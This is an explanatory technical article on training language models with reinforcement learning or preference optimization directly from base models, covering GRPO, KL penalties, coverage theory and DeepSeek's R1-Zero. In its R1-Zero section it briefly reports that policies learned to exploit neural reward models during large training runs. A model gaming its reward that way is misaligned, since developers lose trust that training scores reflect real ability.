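# Reinforcement learning and preference optimization on base models without supervised fine-tuning

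## Base models, supervised fine-tuning and the usual order of training

Developers usually train a language model to be an assistant or a reasoning system in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model to reproduce example answers token by token. The last stage is either reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, or preference optimization, which trains the model directly on people's judgements of better and worse answers.

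In 2024 and 2025 several groups tried skipping supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the middle stage of training. The best-known result is R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Whether a developer can skip SFT depends a good deal on how the base model already responds to questions.

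### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues the text it is given, and an answer is only one plausible continuation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. When they asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options. Both outputs are reasonable guesses about how a web page would continue, since writing prompts often appear in lists and questions about code often appear in quizzes. Fortune (2022) described the same behavior with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI attributed the behavior to GPT-3's training,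 which taught it to predict the next word in internet text rather than to do what the user wants.

Ouyang and colleagues chose those prompts to illustrate a point, and they add that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. GPT-3 can therefore answer the question, but it divides its probability between answers and other continuations.

A prompt template, which is fixed text around the question, can change, without any training, how often a base model answers instead of merely continuing the text. DeepSeek's template describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons and then answers, and it ends where the assistant's reply should begin. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and used another model to classify each output as an answer or a continuation.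 The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point of R1-Zero, answered less often than any other model tested.

### What SFT changes, and what comes after it

SFT uses the same kind of loss as pre-training on a much narrower diet. For a question $x$ and an example answer $y$ it minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

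where $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, built a set of about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations, and went over it 16 times. For the largest model this took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for pre-training. OpenAI's own gloss was that post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it has little room to add new ones.

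Next, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. The reward model began as a copy of the SFT model with its output layer removed, and it learned to give each answer a single score. Finally, the team trained the SFT model to earn higher scores using PPO (proximal policy optimization), which was the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models at the time. They called the result InstructGPT.

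Apart from an optional extra term that mixes in pre-training text, that last step maximizes what people call the KL-regularized objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts and $\pi$ is the policy, the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers. The first term is the average reward $r$ of the answers the policy generates. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, which in the usual order is the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves towards answers that were improbable under the reference.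 The whole second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

The objective has an exact solution, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, write as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z(x)$ there only to make the probabilities sum to one. The ideal policy is the reference policy, reweighted by reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Every correct answer then gains a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, over every wrong one. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the ideal policy is right 45% of the time. If the reference model is right once in 10,000 tries, the ideal policy manages about 7 in 10,000. An answer with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, aims at this same solution from pairs of preferred and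 rejected answers, with no separate reward model.)

Many recent systems set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that this can be safe when the reward is verifiable, meaning that a rule computes it by matching a known answer or running tests. A learned reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it saw in training, so the penalty keeps the policy close to those answers. A verifiable reward does not have this limitation. R1-Zero used rule-based rewards, but DeepSeek's written objective still includes the penalty.

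### GRPO step by step

The algorithm behind R1-Zero is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that estimate with a comparison among answers to the same question:

1. Sample a group of $G$ answers from the current model. DeepSeek used 64 per question in the 2024 work and 16 for R1-Zero.
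2. Score each answer, giving rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of answer $i$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

5. Update the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

The update maximizes the average over the group of

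$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

minus the KL penalty if there is one. The ratio $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The clipping removes any further gain from raising a good answer's ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ or pushing a bad answer's ratio below $1-\varepsilon$, which keeps single steps small.

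If two of eight answers are correct and rewards are 1 or 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage rises to about 2.65. Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They also object that the original GRPO divides by answer length, which reduces the penalty per token on long wrong answers. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions.

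If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the mean and the formula gives zero divided by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, so it drops this one. Either way, the model learns nothing about correctness from a question it always gets wrong.

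These steps do not require a base model. DeepSeek first applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT on mathematics, and the model's score on MATH rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### pass@k and coverage

How often a group comes up empty depends on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability $p$ and the draws are independent, then

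$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 5% chance of answering a problem correctly on each try has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@8 of about 34% and a pass@64 of about 96%. If its attempts were sampled in groups of 16, about 56% of the groups would contain a correct answer. If the chance per try were one in a thousand, about one group in 63 would contain one.

Averages over many questions can hide this. Suppose one model solves half its questions in 50% of attempts and never solves the rest, while another solves every question in 25% of attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 25%, but the first has a pass@8 of about 50% and the second about 90%. Reinforcement learning would have correct answers to reinforce on every question with the second model, but on only half of them with the first.

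Coverage is how much probability the starting model gives to good answers, which determines how readily sampling finds them. Theorists measure it with a coverage coefficient, a worst-case ratio between the target policy's probabilities and the reference policy's. Experimenters more often use pass@k. Liu and colleagues used pass@8 to judge whether a base model was suitable for reinforcement learning. Every model they tested found enough correct answers to qualify, but the questions were all mathematical and the models had been trained on a lot of mathematics.

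### Why SFT became the default

Ouyang and colleagues made the three-stage order standard, and their results show why others adopted it. Contractors most liked the outputs of the models trained with reinforcement learning after SFT, followed by those of the SFT model, GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt, and raw GPT-3. In direct comparisons, they chose the largest InstructGPT model over raw GPT-3 85% of the time and over GPT-3 with examples 71% of the time.

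SFT serves three purposes in that pipeline. First, it fixes the format, so that a request for a story gets a story. Second, it makes the model more likely to sample useful answers, which matters as much for the human rankings as for the reinforcement learning. If contractors have to rank nine outputs that are all lists of further requests, their rankings can teach a reward model very little about good stories. Third, SFT keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable. Most of the ranked answers came from SFT models, so the reward model was most reliable on similar answers, and the team added a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the SFT model. Without the penalty, a policy can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates.

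None of this proves that SFT was necessary. Ouyang and colleagues did not report a version that went straight from raw GPT-3 to reinforcement learning, so their ranking shows that each added stage helped, but not what would have happened without SFT. The reasons for SFT also matter more in some settings than in others. A rule that checks a final answer does not become unreliable when the policy drifts, and a template can supply some of the format. The remaining reason is sampling, which depends on whether the base model's outputs already include good answers. DeepSeek goes further in interpreting its own system, arguing that SFT can do harm because answers written by people often omit the reflection and checking that a model could otherwise discover for itself.

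### What "skipping SFT" can mean

"Without supervised fine-tuning" can describe three quite different procedures. Zero RL, which was used to train R1-Zero, uses no example answers after pre-training. The model gets questions, generates every answer itself, and receives a reward based on those answers.

Running DPO or KTO directly on a base model skips SFT only in a weaker sense, because the developer still supplies written answers, which are used only in the preference loss. KTO, introduced by Ethayarajh and colleagues, learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. They found that a good enough base model could go straight to KTO with no loss of quality, while DPO still needed SFT for its best results. In their experiments, the SFT examples were a subset of the preferred answers in the preference data, so the model that skipped SFT still trained on those answers, under a different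 loss.

ORPO and similar methods combine the ordinary SFT loss with a penalty on rejected answers, so the model still learns from example answers but without a separate SFT stage. If ORPO succeeds, that is evidence that one training stage can replace two, but it doesn't show whether a model can find good answers on its own, which is what zero RL tests.

### "Cold start" and "base"

"Cold start" has two opposite meanings in this literature. DeepSeek calls the examples for a short SFT stage before reinforcement learning "cold-start data", so in its usage a model with a cold start has had supervised training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) follows this usage and calls the whole stage "Cold-Start Supervised Fine-Tuning". But *Large Language Models Post-training* (2025), a survey, describes R1-Zero as taking a "cold-start approach" because it had no SFT. DeepSeek uses both senses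 in one passage, where the cold-start data is meant to prevent an unstable "cold start phase" of training from the base model. "Supervised warm-up" is a clearer name for the SFT stage.

The term "base model" also leaves open what the pre-training text contained. It means only that the developer has not yet trained the model to answer instructions. DeepSeek says it built the corpus for DeepSeek-V3-Base from ordinary web pages and e-books and deliberately added no synthetic data, but it found that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. Other developers add such text deliberately, either in the main pre-training or in mid-training, a further round of pre-training on selected data such as mathematics. According to Liu and colleagues, the pre-training data for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models, which are often used as the starting point for copies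 of R1-Zero, included question-and-answer pairs. A training run that starts from one of these models has no SFT stage, but the model may well have learned from example answers already.

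## What theory says a starting model must cover

Reinforcement learning and preference optimization start from the probabilities a base model gives to possible answers. Several groups of theorists treat those probabilities as a complete description of the starting model and ask how much probability good answers must have before either method can find them. Their results imply that a supervised warm-up would have to change this probability to be worthwhile, but they don't settle whether anyone needs supervised fine-tuning.

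### The best policy available from a given start

The exact solution of the KL-regularized objective, the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, takes only a few lines to derive. Fix one question and drop it from the notation. The objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\log\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the two sums combine into

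$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}.$$

The denominator does not sum to one, but dividing it by its total, $Z$, turns it into a probability distribution $\pi^*$. The objective then becomes

$$\beta\log Z\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. This policy assigns zero probability to answers that have zero probability under the reference, because giving them any would make the penalty infinite.

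Real language models give almost no sequence of tokens a probability of exactly zero, so the practical question is about very small probabilities. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the problem with the coverage coefficient

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any answer to any question.

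Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference model answers a question correctly with probability 0.001. With $\beta=0.2$, each correct answer gets a weight of $e^5$, about 148. The optimal policy is then correct with probability $0.148/(0.999+0.148)$, or about 0.13. Other values of $\beta$ give very different targets:

| $\beta$ | Optimal policy's success rate | Coverage coefficient |
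|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 7.3 |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 129 |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 957 |
| tends to 0 | tends to 100% | tends to 1,000 |

The coefficient here can't exceed either $\exp(1/\beta)$, which is 148 when $\beta=0.2$, or 1,000, which is one over the starting success rate. It depends on the combined probability of all the correct answers, so a thousand different wordings of the right answer, each with probability one in a million, give the same coefficient as one wording with probability one in a thousand.

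The coefficient can be small because the target is hardly better than the starting model, which is why it is only 7.3 at $\beta=0.5$. If the reference model never answers a question correctly, the optimal policy on that question is the reference policy and the ratio is 1. The coefficient measures how hard the target is to reach, so one has to check separately whether the target is enough of an improvement.

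### What a warm-up could buy

GRPO learns about correctness only from mixed groups, those with both right and wrong answers. If a single answer is correct with probability $p$, their share among groups of 16 is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}-p^{16}.$$

At the success rate of 0.001 used earlier, about 1.6% of groups are usable, so a developer generates about 1,000 answers for each usable group. At the other rate, 0.05, about 56% are usable, and each takes about 29 answers.

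A warm-up that raised the success rate from 0.001 to 0.05 would therefore multiply the number of usable groups by about 35. The developer could also make 56% of groups usable without SFT by drawing about 820 answers per group. In this simple picture, SFT and extra sampling are substitutes, and the choice between them depends on cost.

The benefit shrinks fairly quickly. Raising the success rate again, from 0.05 to 0.2, less than doubles the usable share, from 56% to 97%. At success rates above 0.5 the share eventually falls, and at 0.95 it is back to 56% because so many groups contain only correct answers.

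The calculation holds $p$ fixed, but successful updates raise it, so a model with a low starting rate may improve little for a long time at the start of training rather than fail permanently. SFT can reduce coverage as well as increase it. Because probabilities sum to one, making answers in the style of the examples more likely makes other answers less likely, and some of those may be good answers that look different.

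### The cost of finding a rare answer

Could a cleverer algorithm avoid all this sampling? Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, it could not. They count two things separately: how many answers an algorithm asks someone (or some program) to reward, and how many answers it samples from a model. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, then up to constant factors and some technical conditions the number of samples is at least

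$$\min\big\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\ \exp(R_{\max}/\beta)\big\}.$$

The proof uses a problem with one question and a huge set of possible answers, exactly one of which earns a reward. The reference model gives nearly all its probability to an unrewarded answer and a small remainder to the rewarded one. The algorithm may also sample from other policies, each specified by a direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, but such a policy rarely produces the rewarded answer unless its direction nearly matches a hidden one.

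The algorithm then has two options. It can try directions until one works, and the number it must try grows exponentially with $d$. Or it can draw from the reference model until the good answer turns up, which takes roughly $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ draws. (It could also request a reward for a sizeable fraction of all possible answers, but that is hopeless when the answers are long texts.)

The bound applies to algorithms that have to discover the good answer, so it does not cover SFT, which trains directly on correct answers the developer already has. I think this is the most useful thing about the result for anyone deciding whether to skip SFT. In the theory's terms, an SFT warm-up replaces the reference policy with one that has better coverage. Developers cannot do this for problems whose answers nobody can supply.

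### Saving on rewards without saving on samples

An algorithm can learn from few rewards even when the starting model has poor coverage. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) starts from online DPO, which does need many rewards when coverage is poor. Online DPO repeatedly samples two answers from the current model, gets a label for which is better, adds the pair to the data, and refits the model. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration because a new kind of answer appears only when the model happens to produce one. The description also fits GRPO, which samples from the current model too.

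One constructed problem has two possible answers, and the reference model rarely gives the better one. With constant probability, every policy that Online DPO produces in its first $\tfrac12\exp(1/(8\beta))$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta=0.02$ and about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. A weaker penalty (smaller $\beta$) lets the optimal policy move further from the reference model, but the algorithm still has to sample the better answer by chance.

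Their alternative, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round it samples one answer from the current policy and one from the reference model, and the extra term lowers the probability of the answers that came from the reference. This moves probability towards less typical answers, and the preference data correct the policy when those answers turn out to be bad. Foster and colleagues put the number of rewards XPO needs, for the class of policies they study, at roughly

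$$\frac{d^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features describing an answer, $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the optimum and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. The coverage coefficient does not appear.

However, Foster and colleagues show that if a standard conjecture in complexity theory (the randomized exponential time hypothesis) holds, no algorithm that explores by sampling from ordinary policies in the class can both use few reward evaluations and run fast on every problem in the class. The limit applies to XPO and every other method that changes only the training loss. This is again a worst-case result. In a preliminary experiment, Xie and colleagues found that XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less preference data.

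SpannerSampling, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, accepts the sampling cost and economizes on rewards. It works in two phases:

1. For each question, draw many pairs of answers from the reference model. Request rewards for a pair only if the two answers differ in a way that the pairs already collected do not cover. The number of rewarded pairs stays limited however many pairs the algorithm draws.
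2. Repeatedly fit a reward model to the data and use it to choose new answers to reward. To get each answer, draw candidates from the reference model and accept or reject them at random, with higher predicted rewards making acceptance more likely. Where the collected pairs say too little about an answer, set its predicted reward advantage to zero.

The number of rewards does not depend on coverage, while the number of samples grows with $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, as the lower bound requires. The trained model is also unusual because producing a single answer from the final policy can take on the order of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ draws from the reference model, so some of the search remains after training ends.

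The saving could be large when people label answers or when a proof checker runs slowly. Verifiable rewards in mathematics usually take almost no compute, so the compute used for sampling matters most there.

### Coverage one token at a time

The coefficient looks alarming for long answers. If a solution takes 20 decisions and the model makes each one correctly half the time, the whole solution has probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, even though no single step is difficult.

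Foster and colleagues therefore define a second coefficient, the largest ratio of optimal to reference probability for the next token, given the question and the answer so far. In this example it is 2, while the coefficient for whole answers is about a million. The number of samples that their multi-turn version of SpannerSampling needs depends on the token-level coefficient. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the answer, collecting informative partial answers and sampling continuations from them, so it doesn't have to get all 20 decisions right in one attempt. The coefficient can also be defined over units longer than a token, such as a lemma in a proof.

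The result also assumes that the optimal policy has the same simple form at every token, which good behaviour at the level of whole answers does not guarantee. Foster and colleagues regard it as a proof of concept. Standard GRPO draws each answer from the beginning, so it does not get this benefit automatically.

### Why offline preference methods need more

DPO is usually offline, because its pairs of answers are fixed before training. An online method samples new answers from the policy during training. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that offline methods need a much stronger form of coverage than online methods do.

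The strong form, global coverage, puts a limit on $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for every policy $\pi$. One such policy always gives the answer that is least likely under the reference, so the limit is at least one over that answer's probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ ten-token sequences, so at least one must have a probability of about $10^{-47}$ or less. The weaker form, local coverage, considers only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

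Song and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has three possible answers, only the first two of which the reference policy ever produces. DPO treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as an implicit reward and learns it from the pairs. If the learned rewards for the first two answers are each too low by just 0.01, then with $\beta=0.1$ each answer gets $e^{-0.1}$, about 90.5%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer. No training pair contains that answer, so the DPO loss does not reflect the mistake, although the true KL penalty is infinite.

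An online method would sample the third answer in about one attempt in ten and incur the penalty. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's output stays between $-R'$ and $R'$, the online policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$. Local coverage within that distance is enough to guarantee performance. The guarantee relies on the penalty, because the permitted distance grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. This matters less when the reward is verifiable.

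The negative result proves that a policy can fit the preference data well and still be terrible, but not that DPO will end up with such a policy. Results from HyPO, which adds an online KL penalty to DPO, are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO's summaries won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO's, and its KL divergence from the reference was 49, against 69 for DPO. Both methods started from an SFT model, though, so the experiment tests the mechanism but not the effect of skipping SFT.

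Starting from a base model should make the problem worse. The analysis assumes that the answers in the preference data come from the reference policy, but developers who run DPO on a base model often use answers written by other models. The base model may also give much of its probability to continuations that are not answers. If no preference pair includes those continuations, the loss does not directly lower their probability. SFT would already have removed much of that probability.

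### How pre-training produces coverage

The coverage coefficient depends on the single worst question and answer, which makes it a poor summary of a whole dataset. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a coverage profile instead. For a target distribution $\pi$ and a model $\hat\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

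This is the share of the target's answers to which the model assigns at most $1/N$ of the target's probability, so lower is better.

Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time on a third of the questions, 1% on another third and 0.01% on the rest. If the target is the model's own correct answers, with the wrong ones removed, the three ratios are 5, 100 and 10,000. The profile is two thirds at $N=16$ and one third at $N=1{,}000$, so ordinary sampling can reach a sizeable part of the dataset. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, 10,000, which on its own suggests a hopeless starting point.

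Chen and colleagues prove that the profile tracks the success of best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the example, best-of-16 fails on about 63% of questions and best-of-1,000 on about 30%, close to the profile's values of two thirds and one third.

Pre-training minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the text, but the obvious argument from low cross-entropy to good coverage gives a very weak guarantee. It bounds the coverage profile by the KL divergence from the training distribution divided by about $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of samples. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so an error of 0.01 per token over a 1,000-token answer gives a total of 10. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would then take about $e^{100}$ samples.

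The guarantee is weak because a few badly missed cases can dominate the average. Suppose one kind of answer occurs once in 1,000 examples. A training set of 500 examples then has about a 61% chance of containing no such answer. If it contains none, a model that copies the observed frequencies will give that answer probability zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the model misses only 0.1% of the target's answers.

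The main theorem extends this observation to a much broader class of models. If a model gives a training example $N$ times less probability than the true distribution does, its log-likelihood on that example is lower by $\log N$. A model that did this on many examples would fit the training data worse than the true distribution, so it could not be the best-fitting model. This argument limits how often severe undercoverage can happen, and it does so without adding up every small error along a sequence. The resulting bound has no explicit dependence on answer length, and part of it shrinks as $N$ grows. In this sense, coverage improves faster than cross-entropy suggests.

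Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a graph-reasoning task. As sequences got longer, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to their length, but the coverage profile did not. During training, KL divergence kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse, and at large $N$ the coverage profile predicted pass@$N$ better than KL divergence did. The checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore not be the best one for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing a checkpoint by tournament instead. Each checkpoint's score is the largest share of held-out answers to which any one rival gives at least $N$ times more probability, and the checkpoint with the lowest score wins.

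These results concern coverage of the training text, so if that text rarely contains good answers to some kinds of question, fitting it well will not supply them. The theorem also assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly and that training finds the best fit. Chen and colleagues show that the dependence on sequence length can return when training uses plain stochastic gradient descent with one pass over the data, although normalizing the gradients removes it in the simplified models they study.

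### How far the assumptions hold

Foster and colleagues study linear softmax policies, in which each answer is described by a fixed list of features and training changes only the weights on them. This is roughly like training the last layer of a language model and freezing the rest. They cite some evidence that post-training of full models behaves similarly, but reinforcement learning normally updates every layer and can change the features. Their algorithms depend on the linear form. Foster and colleagues expect the lower bound to be relevant more widely, but note that with a real model the log-probability of each answer is also available, and that proving the same bound with this extra information may be harder.

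Chen and colleagues assume that questions come from the same distribution in pre-training and post-training, which is a more serious limitation for base models. They say that a mismatch would add another coefficient to the bounds. A bare competition problem, or one wrapped in a template with an imaginary assistant, may look quite unlike the pre-training pages that show similar problems being solved. A model could then have good coverage in one format and poor coverage in another, and a better template might provide some of the benefit of SFT with far less effort.

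The proof of the sampling bound also considers only one question, so it doesn't account for learning from easier ones. In real training, the model uses the same weights for many questions, and success on easy ones may improve its chances on hard ones before it has solved any of the hard ones. If that raised the success rate on a hard question from 0.001 to 0.01, the share of usable groups of 16 would rise from 1.6% to about 15%. Measuring coverage only once, before training, would then overstate the question's difficulty.

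Song and colleagues give a small example of this kind of generalization, between answers rather than questions. The second of three answers has features halfway between those of the first and third, and all three start with probability one third. Suppose the data only compare the second with the third, and the second wins. Training shifts weight towards the feature that the second answer shares with the first. A large enough shift takes the probabilities to about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the first answer gains the most even though it never appeared in the data. This helps if the first answer is the best, but otherwise it does harm.

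Finally, rewards for mathematics usually depend only on the final answer. Chen and colleagues point out that covering the right answer is easier than covering a particular chain of reasoning that leads to it. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. GRPO would have plenty of groups with both right and wrong answers to learn from, but they would be poor evidence that the model can reason its way to the answer. Chen and colleagues leave open the minimal conditions for successful reinforcement learning.

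### Predictions

If coverage is the main thing that decides whether a developer can skip SFT, several results should follow.

- The base model's pass@$k$ on the training questions, with $k$ near the group size, should predict the early progress of zero RL better than its size or pre-training loss does. Rapid progress on questions where pass@$k$ is close to zero would point to transfer from other questions, or to a flaw in the theory.
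- A warm-up should help most when the starting success rate is very low, and mainly by making training faster. If it still raises the final score when the base model already succeeds often, SFT must be supplying something besides a first correct answer.
- Larger groups, easier questions or a better template should each replace part of the benefit of a warm-up. If none of them does, the shortage of mixed groups was not the real obstacle.
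- Reinforcement learning that explores passively should mostly make answers the base model already gives occasionally more reliable. Solving many questions that the base model fails even with a very large number of samples would count against this.
- Skipping SFT should hurt offline DPO more than online training with a comparable reward, especially when other models wrote the preference pairs. Pairs sampled from the base model itself should narrow the gap, provided that some of them contain a good answer.

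## The DeepSeek case: R1-Zero and R1

R1-Zero is the natural first test of these predictions because DeepSeek also trained R1 from the same base model, with a supervised warm-up. A January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes both models. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Nature that September. It adds scores for R1 at three intermediate stages of training, which suggest that the warm-up's effects were more mixed than the preprint indicated.

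### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. In its prompt template, DeepSeek told the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. DeepSeek left out advice about how to reason, to see which habits training would produce without it.

DeepSeek gave equal weight to an accuracy reward for verifiably correct answers and a format reward for putting tags around the reasoning. It left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether they are correct. It also avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies learn to exploit them during large training runs, and because retraining the reward models takes more compute.

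Guo and colleagues give these settings:

| Setting | Value for R1-Zero |
|---|---|
| Answers sampled per question | 16 |
| Questions per step | 32 |
| Training steps | 10,400 |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 |
| KL coefficient ($\beta$) | 0.001 |
| Reference model replaced | every 400 steps |
| Longest answer allowed | 32,768 tokens, then 65,536 from step 8,200 |

Each step used 512 answers, so the whole run used about 5.3 million.

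The KL penalty was very weak. In the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective, a $\beta$ of 0.001 multiplies the odds of any correct answer over any wrong one by $e^{1000}$, so in theory the penalty rules out almost nothing. DeepSeek also periodically replaced the reference model. Guo and colleagues explain in the supplement that a policy can drift far from its original reference over thousands of steps, and that replacing the reference balances exploration against stability. The penalty therefore did little to keep R1-Zero close to V3-Base. The base model mattered mainly because early training could only reinforce answers that V3-Base already produced.

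### How far it got, and from what start

DeepSeek's main test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for strong high-school students. R1-Zero's average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

The preprint reported 71.0% instead of 77.9%, and neither version explains the change. The longer answer limit is a plausible reason, since Guo and colleagues credit it with a sudden jump in accuracy and answer length at step 8,200, and the preprint may report an earlier checkpoint. R1-Zero's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, also rose between versions, from 73.3% to 75.8%. But its scores on MATH-500 and two coding benchmarks did not change, which would be odd if DeepSeek had retested a better checkpoint on every benchmark.

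The starting score of 15.6% matters as much as the final one. If V3-Base had a 15.6% chance on every problem, about 93% of its groups of 16 would contain both right and wrong answers, and a warm-up could have made only the other 7% usable. The real share of mixed groups was probably lower, because the average combines easy problems with some that V3-Base may almost never have solved. Still, 15.6% is far above the one-in-a-thousand success rate at which a warm-up should in theory help most. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, accuracy rose from near 55% to about 90%.

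DeepSeek's explanation is close to the theorists' idea of coverage. According to the supplement, the pre-training corpus contained a lot of mathematics and code, so V3-Base could already generate plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to pick out and improve. R1-Zero is good evidence that zero RL can work on a base model like this, but much weaker evidence about one that rarely finds an answer.

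R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment" in which an intermediate version stops to reconsider its solution. The team counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their use rose five- to seven-fold. This is limited evidence of increased reflection, because longer answers contain more of most words, and the list includes "but" and "however". The word "wait", a more specific sign, was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000, around the time DeepSeek doubled the answer limit. Some self-reflection was already present in V3-Base, and GRPO's length bias can lengthen wrong answers by itself, so not all of this behavior was new or useful.

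### What R1-Zero was bad at

R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read. The model mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning and followed it with only a final answer. DeepSeek suspects that the mixing came from V3-Base's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. The accuracy reward did not depend on language, so nothing in training discouraged the mixing.

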